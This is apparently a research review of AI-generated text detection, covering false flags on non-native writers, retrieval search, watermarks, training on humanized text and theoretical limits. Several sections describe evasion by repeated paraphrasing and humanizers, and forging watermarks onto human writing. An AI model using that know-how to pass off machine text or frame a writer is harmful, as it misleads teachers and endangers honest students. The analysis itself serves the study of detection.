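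The difference of five extra flags per thousand posts is statistically significant but tiny compared with the 2023 result for non-native writers. Perplexity can't explain the difference, because it was slightly higher in the posts from the autism forums.

The groups are also approximate, since some people in the autism forums aren't autistic and some in the general forums are. This would tend to hide a real difference. The forums could also differ in age or command of English, which might create a false one. The only detector in the study dates from 2019, so the result is a reason to test current products on autistic writers rather than evidence against those products. *BAID* (2025) provides texts for wider tests of this kind, grouped by disability, age and dialect, including African American and Singaporean English.

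False accusations depend on more than a detector's errors. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which Black teenagers in the US were twice as likely as white or Latino teenagers to report a false accusation of using AI. Yet Stowe and colleagues found that the free detectors tended to flag Black students' essays less often than other students' essays. The survey and the detector tests cover different students, but teachers may also be quicker to suspect some students than others. Emi raises the same possibility for non-native speakers, whose work a teacher might run through a detector more often.

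### Equal averages and unequal rates

A detector can meet its advertised error rate while nearly all of its mistakes fall on one group. If a share w of the writers are learners, then

overall false positive rate = w × rate for learners + (1 − w) × rate for everyone else

Two detectors that both wrongly flag 1% of honest essays can treat learners very differently. For example, if learners wrote 1,000 of 10,000 honest essays, a detector that flags 5.5% of their essays and 0.5% of the others makes 55 + 45 = 100 mistakes, or 1% overall. The learners wrote a tenth of the essays but receive more than half of the false flags, at 11 times the rate of the other students.

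Fauss and Choi (2025), in *A Fairness-Promoting Detection Objective With Applications in AI-Assisted Test Security*, propose limiting the false alarm rate for each group instead of the average rate. In the example, a single threshold strict enough to lower the learners' rate to 1% would lower everyone else's to well below 1%, and the detector would miss more machine-written essays. Separate thresholds would avoid some of that loss, but the school would have to know who is a learner and defend judging the same essay differently depending on its author.

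It also isn't obvious which groups need separate thresholds. *How Short Is Too Short?* found that a single threshold produced very different false positive rates for different kinds of text, and concluded that non-native writing needs its own calibration and test. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, suggests that some of the gap between groups comes from the conditions under which each group usually writes. A fixed exam format may make anyone's prose more regimented, so a threshold set on learners' exam essays could be wrong for the same learners' coursework.

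### Learners who use editing tools

Even a detector with equal error rates on unedited writing can flag non-native writers more often. Emi notes that they are more likely to use ChatGPT to improve their English, and that Pangram flags text that ChatGPT has edited enough. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 64% of human-written abstracts after Gemini had polished them. If 20% of non-native students and 5% of native students polished their work to that extent, and Pangram made no mistakes on unedited writing, then at that rate it would flag about 13% of the non-native students and 3% of the native ones.

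At a school that allows help with language, those flags are false accusations, and non-native students receive four times as many as native speakers. Human editing may carry a similar risk with some detectors, since Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose on the edited manuscripts even though no AI had rewritten them.

In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that rewriting a learner's essay with ChatGPT made detectors less likely to flag it. Detectors like Pangram rarely flag learners' own writing but often flag a chatbot's edits, so the same rewriting would now probably make them more likely to flag the essay.

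## Which defences survive rewording, and at what cost?

Several defences catch most paraphrased machine text, but each has a drawback. Retrieval detection requires a company to keep a record of everything its model writes for users. Detectors trained on reworded text need no such record, but they tend to flag more people who wrote their own text. Watermark detectors rarely flag text that didn't come from a watermarked model, but a thorough paraphrase removes most watermarks.

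### Searching a record of past outputs

A paraphrase changes a text's wording but keeps most of its content, so Krishna and colleagues proposed in 2023 that AI companies search by content. The company turns each output of its model into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It does the same with any text that someone submits for checking, and calculates

score = the highest value of (y · yᵢ) / (|y| × |yᵢ|) over all stored outputs

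where y is the vector of the submitted text and yᵢ is the vector of stored output i. An exact copy scores 1 and a paraphrase usually scores less. With a lower threshold, the company catches heavier paraphrases but also flags more human texts that happen to resemble a stored output.

In the tests, a method that compares words did better than one that compares meanings. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Krishna and colleagues used it to search 9,000 outputs for the sources of answers that DIPPER had heavily reworded. At a 1% false positive rate, BM25 caught 95% of the reworded GPT-2 XL answers, while the vector method, which compares meanings, caught 75%. DIPPER evidently leaves many distinctive words in place, perhaps names and technical terms, so retrieval depends on wording more than its rationale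 suggests.

The largest test used 15 million stored outputs. At a 1% false positive rate, BM25 caught 97.3% of paraphrases when the outputs resembled Project Gutenberg books and 80.4% when they resembled Wikipedia articles, down from 98.3% and 90.0% with one million stored outputs. Krishna and colleagues call both declines slight, although the Wikipedia rate fell by almost ten points. A company's record would be far larger than the test's. ChatGPT had about two billion visits a month at the time, so at one output per visit, its record would grow each month by more than 130 times the size of the test.

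A large record is a particular problem for common topics. If thousands of students ask a chatbot the same essay question, an honest answer is more likely to resemble a stored one. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching only answers from the weeks when an assignment was open. That would shrink the search, but it would still include the chatbot's answers to classmates. Short texts are also harder to match. BM25 caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when given only 20 words, and its results levelled off at around 50 words.

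Repeated paraphrasing weakens retrieval much more than a single pass. Sadasivan and colleagues stored 1,000 machine-written passages and reworded them with DIPPER up to five times. Retrieval caught almost all of them after one round but fewer than about 60% after five. The database was too small for its size to explain the drop. Repeated rewording also preserved the content less well. In a separate check of DIPPER's paraphrases, human judges rated 70% of first-round versions and 61% of fifth-round versions at least 4 out of 5 for keeping the content.

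Storing the text is cheap. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's output in 2023 would fill about five terabytes a month, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk. Privacy is a bigger problem, because anyone who can query the record can learn something about other people's conversations. Krishna and colleagues propose giving access only to trusted users such as teachers, returning only a yes or no, and limiting the number of queries. Users could also escape detection by asking the company to delete their data, as European privacy law allows. Krishna and colleagues argue that detection is a good enough reason to override such requests temporarily, but they are computer scientists, and a court might disagree.

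Retrieval also makes it easy to frame someone. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a teacher who asks a chatbot to paraphrase a student's essay. The company stores the paraphrase, and the student's original then matches it. This worked every time in their test. The same thing could happen by accident. If a student asks a chatbot to tidy up an essay, the company stores a near-copy, which could later match the student's own untouched draft. A company that also stored prompts could see that the essay came first, but it would have to search even more of its users' private writing.

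A company's record covers only its own models, so a search finds nothing if someone uses another company's chatbot or runs an open model on their own computer.

### Watermarks and the length of a text

A watermark can survive rewording if the text is long enough. The green-list test statistic grows with the square root of the length, so if rewording halves the excess of green words, the text has to be four times as long to reach the same score.

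In 2023, Krishna and colleagues found that watermark detection withstood paraphrasing better than the other detectors they tested, except their own retrieval method. Passages of 300 tokens often kept enough of the watermark to be detected after one paraphrase. However, Sadasivan and colleagues found that five rounds of paraphrasing lowered detection to below 20%, and that with passages of 50 or 100 tokens, repeated paraphrasing reduced the test's accuracy to close to chance.

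Google's SynthID-Text works on a similar principle. It draws several candidate words from the model and picks one in a knockout tournament based on secret random scores, so the chosen words score higher than they would by chance. Masrour and colleagues followed Google's published method to produce 1,000 marked texts of 200 tokens each with a small Gemma model. At a 1% false positive rate, the test detected 66.5% of them. After one pass through DIPPER, it detected 1.5%, barely above the false positive rate.

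Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, found that paraphrasing almost completely removed three watermarks, including an open-source version of SynthID-Text. The watermark tests missed 199 of 200 paraphrases of texts they had originally caught. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because all 200 paraphrases came from only 20 texts. The tests had also missed 70% to 83% of the watermarked texts before any rewording, far more than in other studies, so the watermarks in this experiment were unusually faint.

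Tamim and Khan also summarize WaterPark, a larger 2025 comparison of ten watermarks. In that study, moderate paraphrasing cut the detection rate of SynthID-Text from 99.8% to 49.8%. A single paraphrase by ChatGPT brought the detection rate of all ten watermarks below 30%.

### The watermarks of 2026

Text watermarks spread in 2026 because the European Union's AI Act requires companies to make generated text identifiable by machine. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking text from every Claude model launched in the EU from 2 August 2026, wherever people use the model. Companies had until 2 December to make older models comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). CEPA, a policy institute, lists Google's Gemini among the marked systems. In October, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*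 set out a phased introduction and called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own figures for its text watermark. The test catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target of 1% false positives, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

The detection rate falls by more than the amount of editing would suggest. If the scores of marked and unmarked passages both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold that flags 1% of unmarked passages is 2.33 above their average. To catch 80% of marked passages at that threshold, the marked average must be 3.17 above the unmarked one. After the edits, a rate of 17% implies a gap of only 1.37, so changing 25% of the words removed 57% of the signal. If changing a word removed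 only that word's share of the signal, the test would still catch about half the passages. Changing one word probably also spoils OpenAI's mark on the neighbouring words, as it does with the green list. With the weakened signal, the test would need passages of about 1,070 tokens to catch 80% again.

The table compares detection rates at 1% false positives.

| Watermark and test | Length | Change to the text | Caught before | Caught after |
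|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, Krishna and colleagues | 300 tokens | heavy DIPPER paraphrase | 100% | 57% |
| Green list, Sadasivan and colleagues | 300 tokens | DIPPER paraphrase | 99.8% | 81% |
| Green list, Sadasivan and colleagues | 300 tokens | paraphrase by a Llama 2 chatbot | 99.8% | 55% |
| SynthID-Text, Masrour and colleagues | 200 tokens | DIPPER paraphrase | 67% | 2% |
| OpenAI's, Rijo | 200 tokens | a quarter of the words changed | 80% | 17% |

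The older green-list watermarks look stronger here, partly because the texts were longer and came from base models, which choose less predictable words. A chatbot often assigns nearly all the probability to one next word, and a watermark then has little effect on which word is chosen.

The United Nations University reports Anthropic's warning that heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation or combining the text with other material can destroy its watermark. The university also notes that the EU's code of practice excludes texts under 200 tokens, which are too short for a reliable signal.

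Newer research designs have the same weakness. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) introduces a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through a few of many sub-networks. After one paraphrase, its test detected 34.9% of marked texts from one model and 57.0% from another. *VOW* (2026) found that no watermark it tested remained reliably detectable after paraphrasing, and the detection rate for its own watermark fell below 10%. Replacing words with synonyms reduced detection much less, the reverse of what Shill and Nandi found for Binoculars. A changed word removes watermark evidence only at its own position and those next to it, however unlikely the new word is.

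Watermarks produce fewer false positives. The test in *WoE Wrote It?* flagged at most 1.1% of innocent texts after the same paraphrasing, whereas Binoculars flagged 14% of paraphrased human texts in Shill and Nandi's test. A paraphraser without the secret key can produce the watermark's pattern only by chance. However, Tamim and Khan's version of SynthID-Text flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts.

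Open models are harder to watermark because the software that picks each word usually adds the watermark, and anyone who runs an open model can leave that step out. *OpenMarkX* (2025) presents a way to watermark these models. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, the two schemes in its comparison detected 25% and 32% of texts after one paraphrase, and 12% and 17% after three.

The company that adds a watermark also decides who can test for it. OpenAI is giving access to researchers first. Google released its SynthID detector worldwide in October 2026, but *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) describes it as a tool for images and videos. Restricting access makes it harder to keep rewriting a text until it passes, an advantage Krishna and colleagues also claim for retrieval. But restricting access may also prevent a student who wants to contest a flag from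 repeating the test.

### Human writing that carries a mark

Someone who learns enough of the secret pattern can put it into human writing, which researchers call spoofing. Sadasivan and colleagues studied a large amount of text from a small marked model and worked out roughly which words were green after each of 181 common words. A person using a tool that suggested those words could then write sentences that the test classified as the model's. AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013, so the forged human texts almost always scored higher than the genuine machine ones.

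That experiment used the green-list design of 2023, but Tamim and Khan cite work from 2025 that extended spoofing to SynthID-Text. A study of text marking for the European Commission (2026) defines reliability to include how hard a mark is to forge. Tamim and Khan also point out that a model trained on the output of a marked model can inherit traces of the mark, so a positive test may point to a company whose model never produced the text.

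Human work will probably be watermarked far more often through ordinary use than through forgery. Anthropic plans to watermark all text that Claude generates, including people's own drafts that Claude has rewritten or translated. At a school that allows this kind of help, a flag on such a draft is a false accusation. A good watermark would probably lead to more false accusations than Binoculars does, and non-native writers would again face a disproportionate share of them.

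### Training on rewritten text

Teachers and editors usually can't wait for an AI company's help, so developers try to train ordinary detectors to withstand rewording. RADAR, a detector from 2023, was trained alongside a model that paraphrases machine-written text. The paraphraser is rewarded whenever the detector classifies a paraphrase as human writing. The detector learns to distinguish these paraphrases from human texts, and its training examples get harder as the paraphraser improves.

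The contest did make RADAR robust. In tests by Perrone and Romano, its detection rate held up well when a model rewrote its own text. But robustness alone doesn't make a detector useful, since one that gave every text the same score would also be unaffected by rewording. When Masrour and colleagues ran RADAR on student essays at its default threshold, it caught 79% of the humanized machine essays but also flagged 52% of the human ones. With the threshold set to allow 5% false positives, it caught 3% of the plain machine essays and 5% of the humanized ones, no better than chance.

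In *DAMAGE* (2025), Masrour and colleagues, who all work for Pangram, examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasers and sorted them into three tiers by the fluency of their output. They added text from the most fluent tier to a detector's training data. They also ran human texts through the tools and kept them labelled "human". They wanted to teach the detector to ignore the tool's effects and judge the original text.

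The table gives the results at each detector's default threshold, on student essays.

| Training data | Humanized machine essays caught | Human essays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No humanized text | 73.07% | 0.27% |
| Text from the most fluent tools | 97.47% | 3.40% |
| Text from all the tools | 98.93% | 6.00% |

For every 1,000 humanized and 1,000 human essays, training the detector on output from the most fluent tools let it catch 244 more humanized essays but made it falsely flag 31 more human ones. (A second table in the paper gives a negligibly different false positive rate of 3.47%.) With the other tools' output added, the detector caught about 15 more humanized essays and falsely flagged about 26 more human ones, so Masrour and colleagues left those tools out.

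Much of the first improvement came from the detector flagging essays more readily. When Masrour and colleagues set the thresholds so that both detectors flagged 5% of human essays, the one that had never seen humanized text caught 95.7% of the humanized essays, and the one trained on the fluent tools' output caught 98.3%. The extra training more than halved the misses, but it helped far less than it appeared to at the default thresholds. A 5% false-positive rate is also too high for accusing students, and the paper has no comparison at 1%.

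Masrour and colleagues also trained a rewriter specifically to evade their own detector, which still flagged 93.2% of its output at the default threshold. They think the language model inside the rewriter leaves patterns that such training can't remove, which agrees with the research on fingerprints. They tested only one fairly simple attack on their own detector, so a more determined attacker might do better.

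Pangram (2025) describes the same trade-off in its commercial product. The company has several internal models that catch humanized text almost perfectly, but it doesn't release them because they flag more human writing. It says protecting human writing matters more than catching every humanizer. Pangram gives no error rates for these models, so outsiders can't judge how many false flags the extra detections would bring. The results in *DAMAGE* are the best public indication.

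The released version caught between 90% and 100% of the output of 20 tools in Pangram's own August 2025 benchmark, but it flagged fewer than 4% of the abstracts run through one humanizer in the later study by Karr and colleagues. The company's decision protects honest writers, but it also lets some text from tools like that one go undetected.

Pangram says that humanizers often insert odd synonyms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", but warns that non-native writers make similar mistakes. A detector that treats clumsy wording as evidence of a humanizer could therefore flag learners of English for the errors that now help protect them from being flagged. This may partly explain why training on the less fluent humanizers raised the false positive rate. About 39% of the essays in the datasets that Masrour and colleagues used for testing came from collections of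 learners' writing, but the paper doesn't report false positives for them separately.

### Undoing a paraphrase or adding another

A detector could also try to reverse the rewording and score the result. Rivera Soto and colleagues have proposed paraphrase inversion, in which a model learns from pairs of originals and paraphrases to turn a paraphrase back into something like its original. Shill and Nandi's defence instead paraphrased every text again, which destroyed more evidence than it recovered.

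Inversion might avoid that loss, but whoever runs the detector can't know which texts have been paraphrased. Inverting every text would also rewrite the human ones, and an inverter trained to produce machine originals could make the human texts look machine-written. The two-sided test would show how serious this problem is.

Other detectors classify a text by how much it changes when rewritten. Perrone and Romano describe RAIDAR, which has a language model rewrite the text and measures the difference. Models change machine-written text less than human text, and Perrone and Romano's own rewrites show the same pattern. A related detector, GECScore, compares a text with a grammar-corrected copy, and its developers reported that it withstands paraphrasing. An essay full of mistakes changes a lot when corrected, so it looks human. A learner whose teacher had already corrected the essay would lose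 that protection, as they would with detectors that count errors directly.

### Who has to cooperate and who bears the errors

| Defence | Who must cooperate | Rewording it withstands | Who bears the cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | the company that runs the model | one heavy paraphrase, but not several | people whose own writing resembles a stored output |
| Watermark | the company that runs the model | light edits to long texts | teachers and editors, who miss reworded text; people who had a model polish their own draft |
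| Training on rewritten text | nobody outside the detector's maker | many humanizers, with large differences between tools | honest writers, possibly learners most of all |

Krishna and colleagues suggest combining retrieval with watermarks, since the same company can run both. The detection and false positive rates depend on how the two tests are combined. Suppose one test catches 80% of paraphrased texts, the other catches 20%, each flags 1% of human texts, and their errors are independent. If a text is flagged when either test is positive, the pair catches 84% of paraphrased texts and flags about 2% of human texts. If both tests must be positive, false positives fall to 0.01%, but the pair catches only 16% of paraphrased texts. In practice, the errors wouldn't be fully independent, because both tests could flag a student's essay that a chatbot had polished.

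## Does theory set a limit on detection?

Theory does set a limit on detection, and the limit gets stricter as human and machine writing become more alike. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that no detector can exceed this limit. They also predicted that the two kinds of writing would become more alike as models improved, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Plain chatbot output in 2026 is still so unlike human writing that the limit hardly affects its detection. The limit matters more for reworded text, imitations of a particular writer and very short texts.

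### Total variation distance

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how much two sources of text differ. Take any rule that flags some texts and not others, and subtract the share of human texts it flags from the share of machine texts it flags. TV is the largest difference that any rule can achieve. It is 0 if people and the machine produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text. As a formula,

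TV = ½ × the sum over all texts x of |m(x) − h(x)|

where m(x) is the probability that the machine writes text x and h(x) is the probability that a person does.

Suppose only three texts are possible. People write text A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, while a machine writes A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%. Flagging only C catches 50% of machine texts and wrongly flags 20% of human ones. No rule gives a larger gap between these two rates, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.3. Flagging B as well would raise both rates by 30 percentage points and leave the gap unchanged.

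*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes an ideal detector that knows both probabilities for every text and always picks the more likely source. Even this detector makes mistakes on texts that both sources produce. If half of all texts are machine-written, its error rate is ½ × (1 − TV), or 35% in the example. Better training can bring a real detector's error rate closer to this limit but not below it.

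### The bound

A detector with a fixed threshold is a rule of this kind, so

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

Sadasivan and colleagues turn this into a limit on AUROC, which is the area under a curve of the detection rate plotted against the false positive rate. The curve has to stay on or below a line that starts at height TV and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. In a square with sides of length 1, the space above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV and an area of (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting the triangle from the square gives

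AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 1% if scores follow bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 83% |

A total variation distance (TV) of 0.5 between human and machine text allows a respectable AUROC of up to 0.875, but a detector that flags 1% of human texts can then catch at most 51% of machine texts. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

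The last column shows that even the best detector may fall well short of the bound. Its values hold if the ideal detector's scores for human and machine texts follow two bell curves of equal width. Sadasivan and colleagues show that a detector can reach the bound exactly, but their example is artificial. In it, the machine writes some texts that no person would, never produces the most common human texts, and produces all other texts as often as people do.

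### Does the difference shrink as models improve?

The proof holds for any two sources of text, whatever the TV between them. The prediction that detection will get harder also requires TV to fall as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues call this an assumption and support it with two experiments, because there are far too many possible texts for anyone to measure TV directly for real writing.

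The first experiment used small neural networks trained on 20,000 three-token sequences from an artificial language, for which TV could be calculated exactly. Larger networks had a lower TV. The second experiment sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and replaced every token with its group's label, which left few enough sequences to count. The estimated TV between web text and GPT-2's output fell steadily from the smallest version to the largest.

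The models in both experiments had been trained only to imitate their training text, and larger models do that better. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) treats convergence with human writing as "the intended goal of LLM training" and infers that detection will work only for a time. That goal fairly describes how a base model is trained, but the later training that turns it into a chatbot can move its writing away from the human average.

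Several comparisons suggest that text from base models is harder to tell from human writing than text from models with further training. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style in English. Xu and colleagues found that commercial detectors were much more likely to mistake base-model text for human writing. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports that a detector was 97.33% accurate on a base model and perfect on some versions with further training. This last result is weak evidence because the test had only 600 texts from eight models. If each model supplied the same number, the gap comes from two texts.

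The error rates of current detectors provide a better test. Rearranging the first inequality gives

TV ≥ detection rate − false positive rate

so any detector that works well shows that TV is high. In the tests by Epoch AI, Pangram made no mistakes on the human or the plainly prompted passages. Allowing for chance, TV for 500-word passages like these is probably at least 0.98. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports a test in which Pangram's AUROC never fell below 0.998, which requires a TV of at least 0.94.

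These figures don't show whether TV has risen or fallen since 2023, because nobody knows what it was then. The poor detection rates of that year may have been due to weak detectors rather than a low TV. But even if TV has fallen for plain chatbot output, it hasn't fallen enough to make detection unreliable.

Imitation seems to reduce TV more than general ability does. Pangram missed 10% of Epoch AI's style imitations, which implies a TV of at least about 0.90. For scientific writing, the best detector's results imply a TV of at least 0.76. The true values could be higher, since a better detector might catch some of the misses. *When Detection Fails* (2025) likewise found that models trained on real social media posts were much harder to detect than models given only a topic. More capable models may also be better imitators, so Sadasivan and colleagues' prediction could still come true for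 people who ask for imitation.

### Longer texts and several texts

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that small differences add up. If a detector has n independent samples from the same source, the TV between the two possible sets of samples approaches 1 as n grows. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC is roughly proportional to

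(1/TV²) × log(1 / (1 − AUROC))

where TV is the distance for a single sample. Halving TV therefore means that the detector needs four times as many samples.

For example, suppose the only difference between a machine's writing and a person's is a feature that appears in 55% of the machine's sentences and 45% of the person's. The total variation distance (TV) for one sentence is 0.1, so a single sentence is nearly useless for detection. In 100 independent sentences, the feature appears about 55 times in machine text and 45 times in human text, with a standard deviation of 5. A detector that counts the feature catches about 38% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. With 400 sentences, it catches about 95% at the same rate.

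This is consistent with the bound, which applies to whatever text the detector receives. For a 500-word essay, the relevant TV is between human and machine essays of that length, and this TV is usually much larger than the one between single sentences.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that sentences are independent. Sentences in an essay share a topic and an author, so the hundredth adds less evidence than the first. In the extreme case, repeating one sentence a hundred times provides no more evidence than the sentence alone. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent sentences by adding terms that grow with the strength of the dependence. Schnell notes that extra text can't make the ideal detector worse, but that its error falls to zero only under further assumptions about how the evidence accumulates.

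Sadasivan and colleagues also object that a teacher can't ask a student to write many essays for one assignment. The argument by Chakraborty and colleagues works better for their main example, a social media account with hundreds of posts, although a person may have edited some of those posts.

In the paper's experiments, the AUROC of several existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as texts got longer. Giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing lowered one detector's results by about 15%, but longer paraphrases were still easier to detect than shorter ones.

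Another of their results is less convincing. They estimated that the best possible AUROC rises from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. Few six-word sequences occur twice in a sample of 1,000 passages, so two sets of human-written texts would also look very different by this measure.

*Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) proves that a detector needs more sentences as the share of human-like passages in a machine text rises. If half the sentences are indistinguishable from a person's, the TV for an average sentence is halved, so by the rule above the detector needs about four times as many sentences.

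### Stored records and watermarks

Krishna and colleagues reply that the proof doesn't apply to retrieval detection, because searching stored outputs works equally well however human the text sounds. Retrieval does avoid the problem, but the inequality still holds. With a stored record, TV measures the distance between human writing and the texts the model has already written, rather than everything it might write. A person almost never produces one of those stored texts by chance, so TV is close to 1 and the bound allows nearly perfect detection.

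A watermark deliberately makes machine text differ from human text. Even if a model's unmarked writing matched human writing exactly, someone with the secret key could still find more "green" words, the ones the watermark favors, in a long marked text than chance would explain. Sadasivan and colleagues accept that the total variation distance (TV) between watermarked and human text can be high.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised a related objection that applies to all models. Computers choose words using pseudorandom numbers, which are fully determined by a starting number called the seed. For a given request, a model can produce only one text per seed, and a person is extremely unlikely to write any of those exact texts. So in principle, TV is almost 1 even without a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues answer that no practical program could exploit this without knowing the seed. They prove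 the bound again for detectors with realistic computing time, with a negligible correction.

### Rewording

Rewording machine text changes one of the two sources, so it can lower TV. If a rewriter lowered TV from 0.95 to 0.60, the highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives would fall from 96% to 61%, and retraining the detector could not recover the difference. A rewriter with a distinctive style could instead raise TV, which may be why detectors recognise some paraphrases more easily than the originals.

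*On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under strong assumptions about how people write, repeated rewriting can bring machine text close to a human target. Real paraphrasers may not meet those assumptions.

A drop in detection after rewording doesn't prove that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text has fallen. The detector may be unfamiliar with the new style, as the retraining experiments by Masrour and colleagues showed.

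If the same program rewords both the human and the machine texts, the total variation distance (TV) between them can't rise. If it did, a detector could beat the limit TV sets for the original texts by running the program on them first. Shill and Nandi's two-sided tests found no significant rises, which is consistent with this. A particular detector could still improve if the program removed something that had caused some of its errors.

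### Groups of writers

The bound also applies when the human source is one group of writers, or a single writer. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, uses it to derive a minimum false positive rate for each group:

false positive rate for the group ≥ detection rate − TV between the group's writing and machine text

Suppose the total variation distance (TV) from machine text is 0.97 for native speakers' essays and 0.80 for learners' essays. A detector that catches 90% of machine texts must then flag at least 10% of learners' essays, while the inequality sets no minimum for native speakers. If the detector is to flag no more than 1% of learners' essays, it can catch at most 81% of machine texts. With a single threshold for everyone, a school has to accept either more false accusations of learners or more missed machine text.

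Garland points out that this problem doesn't depend on models getting better, because a large student body might include people who happen to write much as a model does. In Garland's example, 10% of students write within a total variation distance of 0.05 of machine text, and a detector catches 80% of machine texts. The detector must then flag at least 7.5% of all honest essays, or 750 out of 10,000.

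The inequality is sound, but the numbers are illustrative, as Garland acknowledges. Garland argues that they are plausible by citing the 61% false positive rate that Liang and colleagues found for TOEFL essays. That rate doesn't show that the essays were close to machine text in total variation distance, because a poor detector can flag writing that a better one would easily recognise as human.

The ETS study of GRE essays is stronger evidence, and it suggests the opposite. Its detectors could be both accurate and unbiased only if TV was high for the learners too. The group limit is more likely to matter for short answers, for machine text that imitates a learner, and for tasks that leave the writer little freedom. Garland expects human and machine writing to be closer in a 500-word summary of a set article than in a personal reflection.

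Guaranteeing a low false positive rate for every student is harder than guaranteeing a low average across a group. If even one student's writing is within a total variation distance (TV) of 0.05 from machine text, a school that guarantees each student a false positive rate of at most 1% can catch no more than 6% of machine texts. The school can't easily find out whether it has such a student, because a few essays are far too little writing to estimate one person's TV.

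## What can a detector's verdict be used for?

A flag from a good detector is a reason to look more closely at a text, but it is seldom enough on its own to justify punishing the writer. A clean result is even weaker evidence, because machine-written text can also pass after rewording. Detectors are more useful for estimating how much of a large collection is machine-written, since a researcher can correct the total for a known error rate but can't correct a single verdict that way.

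### What one flag proves

Suppose a school receives 1,000 essays and chatbots wrote 100 of them. A detector that catches 90% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text will flag 90 of those essays and nine of the 900 honest ones, so 90 of its 99 flags are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of texts that are machine-written, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate.

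| Case | Machine essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Flags that are right | Unflagged essays that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 90%, F = 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% | 1% |
| Rewording cuts D to 30% | 30 | 9 | 77% | 7% |
| D = 90%, F = 61% | 90 | 549 | 14% | 3% |

In the second row, rewording removes 60 guilty students from the flagged group but leaves all nine honest ones. The share of flagged students who are honest rises from one in eleven to almost one in four, although the detector flags honest essays at the same rate as before. A clean result also loses most of its value, because one in 14 unflagged essays is machine-written, compared with one in ten of all essays.

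The third row uses the average false positive rate that Liang and colleagues measured on TOEFL essays in 2023. If every honest student wrote like the people in that sample, six in seven flags would be wrong.

A flag multiplies the odds that a text is machine-written by the ratio D/F. The odds in the example start at 1 to 9. A ratio of 90 raises them to 10 to 1, and a ratio of 30 raises them to about 3 to 1. For the TOEFL essays the ratio is about 1.5, so a flag hardly changes the odds.

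The share of flags that are correct can also change while the detector stays the same. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites surveys by the Higher Education Policy Institute in which the share of UK undergraduates who put AI-generated text straight into their submissions rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. If those were shares of essays, 74% of flags from the first detector in the table would have been correct in 2024 and 92% in 2026.

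Teachers often test only the essays that already look suspicious. That makes a flag more reliable if the suspicion comes from something outside the text, such as a student who can't explain the argument. If it comes from smooth, predictable prose, the teacher is counting the same evidence twice, because detectors also flag prose for being predictable.

A second detector's verdict also adds less evidence than it seems to, because detectors that respond to the same habits of wording will wrongly flag the same people. The seven products in the 2023 study all wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays. If they had made their mistakes independently, all seven would have agreed on at most about three.

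### Choosing the tolerated error first

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that before choosing a detector, an institution set a limit on the false positives it can accept, which they call a policy cap. To compare detectors, they adjust each one's threshold until it meets the cap and then count the machine texts it misses. This is the same calculation as a detection rate at 1% false positives, except that the institution picks the percentage.

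Their test used 1,992 human texts from before 2020, made up of 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart of similar length for every human text. The detectors were Pangram, Originality.AI, GPTZero and an old, open RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2's output.

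The table gives error rates for the three commercial products and the average length of the human texts. The miss rates are for whichever of the four models' texts each detector missed most often.

| Texts | Human texts flagged: Pangram | Originality.AI | GPTZero | Machine texts missed: Pangram | Originality.AI | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts, 967 words | 0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
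| Résumés, 790 words | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| News, 460 words | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Blog posts, 199 words | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 4.5% |
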